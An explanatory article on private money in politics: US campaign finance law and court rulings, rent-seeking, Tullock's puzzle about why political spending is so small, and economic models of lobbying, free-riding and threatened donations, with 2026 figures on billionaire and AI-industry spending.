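# The limits on buying political power: why political spending is small, why it often fails, and whether AI fortunes would change that

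## How does private money enter politics, and what could it buy?

Private political money is what people, companies, trade unions and other groups spend to influence who holds public office and what governments do. It pays for advertising, campaign staff, polling and lobbyists' salaries. Democracies regulate it in very different ways. Most research on its effects comes from the United States, partly because federal law there leaves much political spending unlimited but requires candidates and committees to disclose most of what they raise and spend. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why the sums, which look enormous to an ordinary voter, are so small compared with the favours that governments hand out.

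People who try to buy political power may want different things. Some want more votes for a candidate, a party or a proposed law. Some want an office for themselves, such as a governorship or the presidency. Others want people already in office to do something for them, for instance grant a tax exemption, award a contract or drop a regulation. Success at one does not bring success at the others. A donor can pay for a winning campaign without changing how the new senator votes, and a trade association can get a sentence into a tax bill without persuading any voters. So evidence that advertising shifts few votes does not show that lobbying fails.

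### The channels

The most direct way to put private money into politics is to give it to a candidate's campaign. The candidate can spend the money where the campaign needs it most, which makes these gifts valuable and is why lawmakers watch them most closely. Donors can also give to political parties.

Independent spending pays for advertising that backs or attacks a candidate but, as USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* explains, may not be coordinated with the candidate's campaign. A rich person can buy such ads alone, but large donors often prefer a super PAC, a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, explains in *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs* that a super PAC may not pass any of its money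 on to a candidate. Some independent spending, which critics call "dark money", comes from groups that do not disclose their donors, so published totals for individual donors are best read as minimums.

Self-funded candidates pay for most of their campaign from a personal fortune, so they owe nothing to donors and don't need to spend time courting them. Private money also pays for campaigns for or against ballot measures, which are proposed laws that voters accept or reject directly. Many American states and cities hold such votes, but the federal government does not.

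Private money can also enter politics through lobbying, which does not depend on elections. Companies, charities, unions and local governments pay people to make their case to legislators and officials, often on details of law that few voters hear about. The fee mainly buys access, meaning a chance to make a case to an official in person, without any promise of a decision. Donations may help secure the same access, and a company that wants something from government will often use both.

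### What United States law limits and what it leaves open

In the early 1970s Congress tried to cap nearly all of this money in federal elections. Its law limited an individual's gifts to a candidate to $1,000 per election and independent spending to $1,000 a year for each candidate. It also limited a campaign's total spending and a candidate's use of personal money. On January 30, 1976, the Supreme Court kept the limits on gifts and struck down the limits on spending. According to the FEC's summary of the case, *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Court reasoned that limiting political money also limits political speech, because almost every means of reaching a mass audience costs money. The government would therefore need a strong reason to impose such a limit.

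The Court accepted preventing corruption, or the appearance of it, as such a reason, but only for limits on gifts. A large gift to a candidate can be made in exchange for a favour. Spending that the candidate did not arrange is a less effective way to buy one, and candidates who use their own money depend less on anyone else's. Defenders of the law also argued that spending limits would put candidates on an equal footing. The Court was not persuaded, and thought that a limit might instead handicap a little-known candidate who has to spend heavily to become known.

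The American rules thus guard mainly against attempts to buy decisions, and do little to stop someone from buying votes or an office.

An individual can give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025–2026, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits*. Primary and general elections count separately, so a donor can give $7,000 to a candidate who runs in both. An individual can also give a national party committee $44,300 a year, plus further amounts for special accounts such as those for legal costs and party buildings. Candidates can put unlimited amounts of their own money into their campaigns as long as they report it, but even a spouse or parent faces the ordinary limit, according to the FEC's *Candidate’s personal funds* (2026). Presidential candidates who accept public funding agree to limit their personal spending to $50,000. States set their own limits for governors and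 state legislators, subject to the Supreme Court's rulings on free speech.

Two court rulings in 2010 loosened the limits on independent spending. Until then, federal law had barred corporations and unions from using their own funds for messages that urged people to vote for or against a federal candidate. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film about Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it on demand shortly before the 2008 primaries. It went to court because it risked penalties for doing so. In January 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the whole ban, though it could have ruled on the film alone. According to the FEC's summary, the Court reasoned that a speaker's wealth or corporate form does not justify limiting political speech, and that independent spending does not give rise to corruption. The Court upheld the disclosure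 rules, and corporations still may not give money to federal candidates.

Super PACs came out of *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided two months after *Citizens United*, the case that often gets the credit. SpeechNow was a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent ads. The appeals court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, as the Supreme Court had said, then neither can gifts to a group that does nothing else. A lower court had earlier disagreed. It pointed to groups in the 2004 election that were independent in name but had close ties to the parties, and, by the FEC's account, it thought such groups were well placed to become "conduits for corruption".

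That disagreement continues. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits, argues in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that a super PAC's money can determine who can run a viable campaign and influence how the winner later votes on a bill. If that is right, independent spending buys decisions as well as votes, and the law draws the line between gifts and spending in the wrong place. This is a factual question, but the courts settled it largely by reasoning about incentives.

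The 2010 rulings changed less for very rich individuals than their fame suggests. Billionaires had been free to buy unlimited independent ads since 1976. *SpeechNow* also let them give unlimited sums to a professional organisation and pool their money with other people's. A donor who can give a Senate candidate no more than $7,000 can give a super PAC any amount. Elon Musk's outside spending in the 2026 congressional elections was about $445 million, according to *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026).

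The most recent change came on June 30, 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), government may now restrict campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official action, or the appearance of such an exchange. This test is narrower than the one from 1976, and a general worry about a donor's undue influence no longer justifies a limit. The limits on an individual's gifts to candidates remain, and money that a donor gives to a party but earmarks for a candidate still counts towards the candidate limit.

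Other democracies cap the spending itself. In the United Kingdom, a party may spend £54,010 for each constituency it contests in the year before a general election, or just over £34 million if it contests all 632 seats in Great Britain. The Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?* lists separate caps for candidates and outside campaigners. But the Electoral Reform Society's *What political finance changes are coming in?* reports that the UK has no cap on donations to parties. France limits both spending and donations. The Assemblée nationale's *Le financement de la vie politique* describes a legal ceiling on each candidate's spending. The Assemblée nationale puts the limits on individual gifts at €4,600 per campaign and €7,500 a year to parties, and companies may not give at all.

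### Rents

Much of what political spenders hope to get from officials is what economists call a rent, a gain that a government decision gives someone beyond what open competition would pay. Suppose a country buys 10 million bags of cement a year at $10 a bag, which covers the producers' costs and an ordinary profit. The only domestic producer then persuades the legislature to ban imports and raises its price to $12. If buyers still take 10 million bags, the extra $2 a bag is a rent worth $20 million a year to the producer, paid by everyone who builds with cement.

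Rent-seeking is spending money or effort to obtain such a gain instead of producing something. The cement firm's spending on lobbyists, donations and advertisements counts because it adds nothing to the country's cement supply. The example also gives a rough limit on what the firm should be willing to pay. If paying makes a one-year ban certain, the firm comes out ahead by paying anything less than $20 million. If the spending only raises the chance of a ban from 25 percent to 50 percent, it is worth at most a quarter of $20 million, or $5 million.

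A lot of political spending is not an attempt to gain rents. People give because they care about abortion, guns or taxes in general, or because they dislike the other candidate. Companies also spend to block rules that would cost them money, in which case the prize is the loss they avoid. The same arithmetic applies in all these cases, even when nobody can put a dollar figure on the prize.

### Measuring what money does

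Studies of campaign spending usually report effects in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A candidate who rises from 48 percent of the vote to 51 percent gains 3 percentage points, increasing their vote share by about 6 percent. In a two-candidate race, the opponent loses the same 3 points, so the margin between them moves by 6 points.

Studies of persuasion often instead use the standard deviation, which measures how widely numbers spread around their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the average. If a party wins 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent in five districts, the average is 50, the squared distances are 100, 25, 0, 25 and 100, their average is 50, and the standard deviation is about 7 points. The measure is useful when the outcome has no natural unit, as when people rate a candidate from one to five. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations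 means an advertisement moved the average rating by a tenth of the usual spread between people's ratings.

It is harder to know whether money caused a result at all. Money goes to likely winners or close races, so comparing spending with results does not show what the spending caused. This is the selection problem, and two invented races for Congress show how badly it can mislead.

In the first race, the incumbent, Reed, is popular, and everyone expects her to win. Companies that expect to deal with her next year give freely. She spends $4 million against her challenger's $1 million and wins 62 percent of the vote. If she had also spent $1 million, she would have won 61 percent. In the second race, the incumbent, Cole, is in trouble after a scandal, and alarmed supporters rush to donate. He spends $12 million against his challenger's $6 million and loses with 49 percent. If he had also spent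 $6 million, he would have received 46 percent.

Money added one point to Reed's vote and three to Cole's, but the election results alone can mislead. Reed had four times the opponent's money and won by 24 points, so someone who looks only at that race may credit the money with the landslide. Someone who compares the two members may conclude that spending drives voters away, because Cole spent $8 million more than Reed and did 13 points worse. In real elections, nobody observes the 61 percent Reed would have won without the money, or Cole's 46 percent. Collecting a thousand races instead of two doesn't help if donors behave the same way in all of them.

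Research on whether money influences political decisions has the same problem. If a bank gives to legislators who already favour light regulation, they will vote for light regulation whether or not the gifts changed anyone's mind.

Researchers try to escape by finding spending that varies for reasons unconnected with how popular a candidate is or how a legislator already leans. They may pick at random which households receive a leaflet, or compare neighbours on either side of a boundary between television markets, who live much alike but see different advertisements. Such designs give much firmer answers about cause, at some cost in scope. A randomised leaflet measures the effect of one leaflet, which may be a poor guide to a year of saturation advertising that an opponent has time to answer.

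## How small is political spending compared with what is at stake?

American campaigns cost about $200 million in 1972, when Tullock's *The Purchase of Politicians* asked why political spending was so small. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) calculates that donors who treated the $200 million as an investment and earned a reasonable return could have expected to get back $250 million to $300 million over time. Public spending and the cost of regulation came to hundreds of billions, so if money bought policy, donors were passing up very large returns.

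Tullock had a particular reason to find this odd, because five years earlier he had argued that firms would spend heavily to win and keep a privilege. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that would pay $99 to be certain of driving out its competitors if it could then earn $100. The same reasoning applies to a firm that wants a tariff or other government protection. Economists had estimated that monopoly cost the United States less than 0.1 percent of its output, and Tullock thought they had left out what firms spend on becoming monopolists. The economist Anne Krueger named such spending rent-seeking in 1974. On this theory, political spending should be a large fraction of the rents that governments hand out, but campaign budgets were far smaller.

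Popular accounts such as Futility Closet's *The Tullock Paradox* (2026) date the puzzle to 1980, when Tullock published a model of rivals competing for a rent. But the question of why competitors seemed to use up so little of the rent had already appeared in the 1972 article. It does not depend on the 1980 model, which predicts how much of the rent they will use up between them.

### What donors gave and what government spent

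Ansolabehere and colleagues returned to the question in a 2003 study in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, using figures from the 2000 election. Candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion for the national races over two years of campaigning, which was 0.15 percent of the roughly $2 trillion the federal government spent in 2000 alone.

That ratio alone exaggerates the puzzle, because much of the budget pays for pensions, health care and interest on the debt, which no single election is likely to change much. If the 2000 elections could shift only 1 percent of federal spending over the following two years, about $40 billion was at stake, and $3 billion is more than 7 percent of that. Including taxes and regulation would raise the stakes, but nobody knows by how much. The gap is harder to explain away for single industries, where donors and beneficiaries are easier to identify.

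| Industry | Gifts to candidates and parties, 2000 | What the government provided | Government dollars per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts | about 10,000 |
| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | about 6,700 |
| Dairy | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports | under 800 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies (1999) | about 50 |

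The last column does not show a rate of return. Most of a defence contract pays for materials and wages. If a tenth of the $134 billion was rent, the industry still gained about $1,000 for each dollar it gave. Oil and gas firms also received only part of the energy subsidies. The figures for gifts are too high as well, because they include money that employees gave for their own reasons.

The best-known example is the sugar subsidy, which survived a 1985 House of Representatives vote on a farm bill amendment by 267 to 146. The economist Thomas Stratmann later estimated that a $3,000 gift from the sugar industry made a member almost certain to vote for the subsidy, and that without the industry's gifts it would have lost by 203 to 210. A government study put the transfer from consumers to sugar producers and processors at $1.1 billion a year. Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that, on these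 estimates, $192,000 of gifts bought more than $5 billion over five years.

The $192,000 works out to $3,000 for each of the 64 votes that the gifts supposedly changed. On the same estimate, four changed votes would have been enough, at a cost of $12,000. Any large buyer of sugar could have bought the votes back at that price, which is a reason to doubt the $3,000 figure. The example depends on Stratmann's estimate of the gifts' effect. If the industry gave mainly to members who already supported the subsidy, the $192,000 changed far fewer than 64 votes, and perhaps none.

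### Why legal limits don't explain it

An obvious explanation is that the law stopped donors from giving more. In 2000 a company could not give its own money to a federal candidate, but it could set up a political action committee (PAC) to collect voluntary gifts, mostly from managers, and pass them on. Unions and trade associations had PACs too. Unlike super PACs, these committees faced a limit, which was then $10,000 per candidate over two years.

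Only 4 percent of PAC gifts to congressional candidates were at or near the contribution limit, and the average gift was $1,700. If every PAC had given the maximum to each candidate it already supported, the total would have been about six times as large. Forty percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had no PAC at all, although government policy surely affects every company of that size. About a third of industries had no firm with a PAC.

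Companies and unions also ignored an easy way to give more. In 2000, their PACs spent about $300 million on running costs and other activities that the parent organisations could legally have paid for directly. If the parent organisations had paid, the PACs could have almost doubled their gifts without raising more money. Organisations that wanted to exceed the limits could also make unlimited gifts to the parties' "soft money" accounts, which were nominally for activities outside federal elections, until Congress restricted those accounts in 2002.

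These companies' executives were just as restrained. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that 94 top executives at 12 large corporations gave an average of $7,500 each to politics over two years, when the legal limit was $25,000 a year. That was about 0.05 percent of their pay. A sample of 15 large companies gave $1.6 billion to charity, compared with $16 million to political campaigns.

### Giving as consumption

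Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most campaign giving is what economists call consumption, meaning that donors enjoy the act itself and do not expect a financial return. People give because they care about a cause, get excited about an election or have a friend who asks, much as they give to public radio.

The sources of the money in 2000 fit this view. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion. Surveys suggested that 21 million people had given, so the average gift was about $115, too little for anyone to expect a tax break in return. Companies, unions and other associations gave about $380 million from their own funds, and most of the rest was public money for presidential candidates.

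Political giving should grow with people's incomes if it is consumption, and with the size of government if it is an investment in favours, because a bigger government has more to hand out. Presidential campaign spending stayed at roughly the same small share of national income from 1912 to 2000, after being about three times higher in the 1880s and 1890s. But American incomes and federal spending rose almost in step, so the national record cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

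The study therefore examined 326 elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000. When a state's income per head rose by 10 percent, spending on its campaigns rose by about 11 percent. After accounting for income, the size of the state's budget made no detectable difference, but this estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with a 10 percent larger budget raising campaign spending by as much as 5 percent or lowering it by as much as 7 percent.

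It is more telling that candidates turned mainly to individuals when they needed extra money. In safe House seats, individuals supplied 48 percent of the money and PACs 46 percent. In close races, which cost much more, individuals supplied 60 percent and PACs 31 percent, and gifts of less than $500 made up most of the difference. Because candidates who needed more could turn to the public, a PAC that threatened to withhold its cheque had little leverage. The study ends with the claim that some 20 million Americans protect themselves from special interests by giving about $100 each.

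### Did the gifts move votes in Congress?

If gifts reliably changed lawmakers' decisions, the consumption view would not explain why companies give so little, since they would still be passing up a bargain. Ansolabehere and colleagues therefore reviewed 36 studies of roll-call votes, which record how each member of Congress voted. According to their abstract, only one in four of the studies supports the idea that gifts buy votes.

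In their own table, the one in four refers to statistical tests, not studies, and many of the studies ran dozens of tests. Of the 472 tests with a reported result, 124 found that more money went with more votes for the donor's side, by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce. Chance would have produced about 12 such results, too few to explain the pattern. One article from 1989 accounts for 100 of the tests but only 6 of the positive results, which lowers the overall share. Of the 34 studies that reported results, 30 found at least one positive result.

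The selection problem creates the opposite bias, since PACs tend to give to members who already agree with them. Ansolabehere and colleagues showed how much this can matter using the scores that the Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, gave House members from 1978 to 1994. The scores measure how often a member voted the Chamber's way, on a scale from 0 to 100.

With the usual statistical controls, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher, and an extra $50,000 from union PACs with a score about 6 points lower. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30 points. The effect of money disappeared when the researchers compared each member only with his or her own record in other years, when gifts were larger or smaller. This comparison removes any lasting difference between members, such as ideology or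 the kind of district they represent.

This is good evidence that corporate and union money did not shift members' positions from year to year on the broad questions the Chamber tracks. It is weaker evidence about narrow questions, because a score built from a dozen or more prominent bills will miss a favour buried in one of them. The method also cannot detect a steady relationship, in which a donor gives the same amount every year and receives the same loyalty. Two other studies that followed individual members over time disagreed with each other, and the one that found an effect concerned banking legislation, where the donors' interests were specific. Political money also has uses that recorded votes would not show, such as gaining access. Organisations spent about ten times as much on lobbying in 1997–1998 as their PACs gave to candidates.

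### The same question in 2026

No count for 2026 covers exactly the same spending as the one for 2000. *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that political advertisers spent more than $12 billion, according to the firm AdImpact, making 2026 the first midterm to cost more than a presidential cycle. AdImpact's total includes state races and ballot measures but covers only advertising. Federal spending is now about $7 trillion a year, so $12 billion is about 0.17 percent of it, compared with 0.15 percent in 2000.

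A count of federal races alone would be lower, but it would still be small compared with federal spending. USAFacts' *How much money are candidates raising for the 2026 midterm?* reports that House and Senate candidates raised about $3.56 billion, excluding super PACs. Cameron reports that the 50 largest donors gave almost $2.8 billion. The two sums can overlap only a little because gifts to candidates are limited. Together they come to at least $6 billion, or about 0.09 percent of federal spending. That is close to the ratio in 1972, when the federal government spent about $230 billion.

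Political spending is still small by a broader measure. The Washington Examiner's *Midterm Countdown* (2026) cites an estimate of $16.7 billion for all state and federal races in 2022, which was less than 0.3 percent of that year's federal budget alone. Lobbying adds a few billion more. The Slate Star Codex post *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds* estimates that in 2018 Americans spent less on elections, lobbying, think tanks and advocacy groups combined than the $12 billion a year the almond industry earned.

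Political spending has hardly changed as a share of national income, as the consumption view predicted. It was 0.04 percent in 2000, according to the 2003 study, and $12 billion is about 0.04 percent of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion.

Cameron reports that 20 people put more than $2 billion into federal races in 2026, close to the $2.4 billion that 21 million people gave in 2000, before adjusting for inflation. One hundred people supplied 64 percent of outside spending, and 1 percent of donors supplied 98 percent of the donations to outside groups. These figures only cover filings through mid-October, so the final totals will be higher.

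Very rich donors may still be consumers in the economists' sense. Musk's $445 million was about 0.05 percent of a fortune close to a trillion dollars. A household worth $200,000 that gave the same fraction would give about $100, which is close to what the ordinary donor gave in 2000. But Ansolabehere and colleagues inferred that donors were not buying favours partly because the gifts were too small to buy any. That reasoning doesn't apply to $445 million, which can matter to a politician whatever the donor's reason for giving it.

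Small donors now protect some candidates from large ones, but not others. In the 2026 Senate race in Texas, the Democrat James Talarico raised $146.3 million for his own campaign. Because each donor could give at most $7,000, the money had to come from at least 20,900 people, and losing any one of them would have made little difference. His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, raised $22.3 million for his campaign and would have needed more than 3,000 new donors giving the maximum to double that. Much of Musk's money went towards supporting Paxton.

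## Why do those who stand to gain spend so little?

Individuals may give to politics because they enjoy it, but a sugar company's owners presumably want every favour that brings in more than it costs. Economists have proposed many reasons why such companies still spend so little. Most are easiest to understand as changes to Tullock's 1980 model of competing spenders.

### Tullock's contest

Several rivals want the same prize, such as the only licence to import cars. Each spends money to win it, and the losers do not get their money back. In a contest model, each side's chance of winning depends on its share of total spending. If side i spends xᵢ, its chance in Tullock's version is

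pᵢ = xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ)

Here n is the number of rivals, and r measures how strongly spending affects the outcome. When r is 1, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the spending, so a rival that does 60 percent of the spending wins 60 percent of the time. When r is 0, all rivals have the same chance, whatever they spend.

Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, set out how much each side will spend. Side i expects to gain pᵢV − xᵢ, where V is the value of the prize. It keeps adding money until one more dollar raises pᵢV by exactly one dollar. If S stands for the sum at the bottom of the formula, that condition is

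r xᵢʳ⁻¹ (S − xᵢʳ) V / S² = 1

Identical rivals all spend the same amount, x, so S equals nxʳ. The condition then simplifies to r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1, and each side spends

x = r(n − 1)V / n²

This is an equilibrium, meaning that no side can do better by changing its own spending while the others keep theirs the same.

If two firms compete for a licence worth $1 billion and r is 1, each spends $250 million, so together they spend half of what the licence is worth. If r is 0.1, each spends $25 million, and their combined spending is only 5 percent of the licence's value. The last column of the table shows how r affects a firm that departs from the equilibrium by spending ten times as much as its rival.

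| r | Each firm spends | Chance of winning after outspending the rival ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 million | 91 percent |
| 0.5 | $125 million | 76 percent |
| 0.1 | $25 million | 56 percent |
| 0.01 | $2.5 million | 51 percent |

The formula holds only if r is below n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two firms. Above that, the formula would have each firm spend more than it could expect to win, so a firm would do better to stay out. If r is so large that the highest spender always wins, the firms' total spending equals the prize on average, as Tullock assumed in 1967.

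A low r can explain low spending, but r would have to be extraordinarily low to explain the sugar industry's. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan 2013) reports that sugar PACs gave $2.8 million over the two-year 1998 election cycle, when federal policy brought the industry about $1 billion a year. If the industry had faced one equal rival, r would have to be about 0.006. At that value, outspending the rival a thousand to one would raise the industry's chance of winning from 50 percent to 51 percent. Including lobbying fees would raise the estimate of r, but it would still be very low.

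Some economists think money has about that little influence. In *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), Tullock suggests that lobbying has diseconomies of scale, meaning that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, which amounts to a low r. Chamon and Kaplan cite a 1999 estimate by Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi, based on American trade barriers, that policymakers would give up $98 in contributions to avoid costing the public $1. Anyone facing that price would soon stop contributing. But the estimate relies on observed contributions, so it would be misleading if industries also influence policy in ways that leave no record.

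### Weak opponents and strong ones

The number of rivals affects total spending less than one might expect. If r is 1, two firms competing for the $1 billion licence spend $500 million in total, and ten spend $900 million. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026), a study of Hungarian firms, also mentions barriers to entry and risk aversion as possible reasons for low spending. But Hillman and Ursprung note that with a common form of risk aversion, rivals still spend quite a large part of the prize's value. None of these factors comes close to explaining a gap of several hundred to one.

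Spending can fall much further if the opponent is weak. Suppose r is still 1, but one firm would gain $1 billion from a tariff and the only organised opponent would lose $10 million. In equilibrium, the firm spends $9.8 million and the opponent about $100,000. The firm wins 99 percent of the time while spending less than 1 percent of what the tariff is worth to it, even though each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

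Many political contests seem to be lopsided in this way. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2021) cites research that found lobbying on only one side in about a fifth of the issues examined. Another study it cites found that the median number of lobbies active on a trade bill in Congress between 1999 and 2014 was one. The sugar programme cost American consumers about $2 billion in 1998, twice what the industry gained, but that was only about $7 per person, too little for most people to campaign over.

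A very strong opponent can also keep spending low by making a fight look hopeless. *Inside the West Wing* (Langtry 2022) models a government that opposes many interest groups at once, using political capital that includes cabinet jobs, committee seats and visits to a legislator's district. The government commits its capital first, and each group then decides how much to spend on lobbying. If the government's capital equals 81 percent of the groups' combined stakes, each group spends 9 percent of its own stake and the government wins 90 percent of the time. If its capital at least equals their combined stakes, the groups spend nothing.

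Langtry then lets the government make deals, conceding some issues in return for resources that it uses to win the others. His example is the 2009 bargain over Barack Obama's health care law. The administration dropped provisions that would have let Americans re-import cheaper medicines, and the drug industry agreed to provide $80 billion towards expanding insurance coverage. Leaked emails show that the industry was also willing to spend $150 million on advertisements for the law, with White House officials helping to decide their content and placement. The $80 billion was far larger than any industry's campaign gifts, but it would not appear in a count of those gifts and lobbying fees. Some of the money that seems to be missing from politics may have gone into deals like this one.

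### Politicians who undersell each other

A government that acted as a single seller could charge more for a favour than a legislature, where many sellers compete. If one group of legislators asks too much, another may be able to pass the same measure for less, an argument that the economics blog Marginal Revolution takes from the economists Roger Congleton and Robert Tollison. This competition pushes the price down towards the amount that would just compensate legislators for what they lose by granting the favour, such as votes.

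*Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1994) argues that the price can fall even lower. Suppose five legislators vote on a bill worth $80,000 to a lobbyist. If it passes, voters punish the whole legislature, and each member loses the equivalent of $10,000 regardless of how he or she voted. If it fails, each member who voted for it loses the equivalent of $5,000, and the others lose nothing.

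A member who expects the bill to fail will want at least $5,000 to vote for it. But the lobbyist needs only three votes and is willing to pay $15,000 for them, so every member can see that the bill will pass. Each will lose $10,000 however they vote, so they may as well accept a trivial sum. The lobbyist gets an $80,000 law for almost nothing, and the legislators together lose $50,000. A dictator who bore that whole loss would have demanded at least $50,000.

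If the bill is worth only $14,000 to the lobbyist, three payments of $5,000 cost too much. The bill may still pass for almost nothing if each member expects the others to support it, or fail if each expects the others to refuse. The lobbyist then does best by spending to make the bill look certain to pass.

In Chen and Zápal's model, a leader approaches committee members one at a time and promises each a reward if the policy passes. A member who knows that the leader could get the votes elsewhere accepts a very small reward, because refusing would only delay the policy. This can happen even if every member dislikes the policy, so Chen and Zápal warn against treating a low price as a sign that nobody objects. Members demand more when the policy cannot pass without their votes. However, the model has only one buyer, and a rival who offered money for votes against the policy could push the price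 up.

If this explanation is right, favours should be cheaper in large, loosely organised legislatures than in small ones or under disciplined parties, whose leaders can sell on behalf of everyone. Rasmusen and Ramseyer support this mainly with anecdotes. Chicago aldermen in the 1890s sold valuable city privileges for between $100 and $25,000 each. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which was strongly organised, took an estimated $2.5 billion in payments from 1966 to 1975.

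American tax law fits this explanation less well. Rasmusen and Ramseyer suggest that committees help legislators avoid underselling one another, because each committee controls access to one kind of law. Yet the 56 members of the two tax committees raised only about $20 million for re-election in a year when they had jurisdiction over $400 billion in revenue. Either committees do little to keep prices up, or donors did not think money would influence the members.

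### Promises that no court will enforce

A company that gives to a senator in the hope of a tax break cannot sue if the tax break never comes, and an explicit bargain would be a crime. Even a senator who keeps a promise cannot stop a later Congress from repealing the law. Buyers who doubt that a favour will last should offer less for it. Rasmusen and Ramseyer trace this explanation to work by William Landes and Richard Posner in 1975 and Fred McChesney in 1987.

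The cement producer from the first section gains $20 million for each year that an import ban lasts. If the ban were sure to last ten years, it would be worth $200 million, ignoring interest. If it has only an even chance of surviving each year after the first, it is worth about $40 million, or a fifth as much. Distrust alone could explain a gap of several hundred to one only if buyers expected politicians to break almost every promise. The sugar industry had little reason to be that pessimistic, since its programme survived the 1985 vote and was still in place in 1998.

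Lobbyists and politicians can also enforce their deals without courts if they expect to deal with each other again. Groll and Ellis (2016) model this repeated relationship in *Repeated Lobbying by Commercial Lobbyists and Special Interests*. A politician who takes the money and does nothing loses future support, and a lobbyist who breaks a promise loses access. This works best for professional lobbyists and politicians who plan to stay in office, and worst for a newcomer seeking a single favour.

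Politicians can also take advantage of lobbyists by raising the price of a favour once they see how much it is worth, which economists call a hold-up problem. *Tullock's Puzzle in Pay-and-Play Lobbying* (Gregor, 2016) describes a policymaker who sells access to two opposed lobbyists, each with a project to propose. A lobbyist with a very valuable project can expect to be charged more, so both lobbyists have a reason to make their projects less valuable to themselves before asking for a meeting. They end up paying little, but they also destroy some of the projects' value, including some of the benefit to the public.

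A legal cap on payments can therefore help the policymaker. Because the cap limits what he can charge, the lobbyists no longer need to spoil their own projects. The argument applies where an official controls access and can set its price, and less to a donor who buys advertisements.

### Free-riding and disguised favours

A tariff on imported sugar helps every domestic producer, including those that paid nothing to get it. Each producer therefore has a reason to let the others pay, which economists call free-riding. A producer that does contribute will stop when another dollar brings it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would bring the industry a hundred.

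In the contest model, the effect can be drastic. Suppose 1,000 producers would gain $1 million each from a tariff, and 100 food manufacturers would lose $10 million each. Both sides have $1 billion at stake. If each side acted as a single firm and r were 1, they would spend a total of $500 million. If the members decide separately, Hillman and Ursprung's formula gives the total as v₁v₂ / (v₁ + v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the stakes of one member on each side. That comes to about $900,000. The manufacturers win ten times in eleven because each has more at stake than each producer.

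So free-riding could explain a gap of a thousand to one even if political spending were effective. It also fits with many large companies having no PAC in 2000. But Hillman and Ursprung describe how groups can overcome free-riding by giving a bigger share of the benefit to members who contribute more, which is possible when the benefit is money that the group can divide.

Free-riding can't explain why defence firms spent less than farmers in 2000 for each dollar of government business. A contract for a fighter jet goes to a particular company, which can't rely on others to spend on its behalf, so if free-riding were what kept spending low, defence firms should have spent much more than farmers.

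Tullock's favourite explanation was that voters punish obvious giveaways, so politicians have to disguise them. Hillman and Ursprung repeat his example of a city that wants to help its bus drivers. Taxpayers would notice a pay rise, so the city runs nearly empty buses on extra routes, which creates more demand for drivers. If the routes cost $10 million a year but leave the drivers only $1 million better off, the drivers have no reason to spend more than $1 million lobbying for them. Someone who compares that spending with the cost of the routes will conclude that the drivers spend ten times too little.

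But disguise does not explain why those who stand to gain spend so little. Sugar policy cost consumers about $2 for every $1 the industry gained, which accounts for only a factor of two in the gap between the policy's cost and the industry's political spending.

Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, argue that both free-riding and the need for disguise should matter less in autocracies, where individuals can seek favours for themselves and rulers can hand them out openly. Hillman and Ursprung review case studies that find more rent-seeking in autocracies, but they describe the available measures as limited and impressionistic. Even with better measures, the comparison would not settle much, because an autocrat is also a single seller. If competition among politicians keeps favours cheap in democracies, favours should cost more in autocracies.

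### Threats that cost nothing

A politician may help an industry because she fears what it will do if she refuses. In Chamon and Kaplan's model of this idea, two candidates want to win, and an interest group cares about one policy but not about who is elected. Suppose the group gives the stronger candidate $2,000 and lets her know it will give her opponent $10,000 if she opposes the policy. The difference to her is $12,000, so she will do as much for the group as she would for an ordinary gift of $12,000.

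The same $10,000 can also influence her opponent. If he refuses to support the policy, the group can give her the full $10,000, which is $8,000 more than she already receives. The group therefore gets $20,000 worth of influence for $2,000. If both candidates support the policy, the group never has to carry out either threat, and the public record shows only the $2,000.

The model makes two predictions that ordinary accounts of vote-buying do not. A group of this kind should never give to both candidates in a race, because the gifts would cancel out. It should also give mostly to candidates who are likely to win easily, because in a close race it can influence both sides through threats alone. Groups that do care who wins should concentrate their giving on close races.

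Chamon and Kaplan tested this with federal records of PAC gifts in House elections from 1984 to 1990. They classed a PAC as a special interest if each party received between 25 and 75 percent of its money, and as partisan otherwise. In races where the winner took at least 60 percent of the vote, only 0.5 percent of special-interest money went into gifts that cancelled each other out. In the closest races, where the winner took no more than 51 percent, 7.4 percent did. Standard models of gifts in exchange for policy predict close to 100 percent in such races, because a group would pay both candidates equally.

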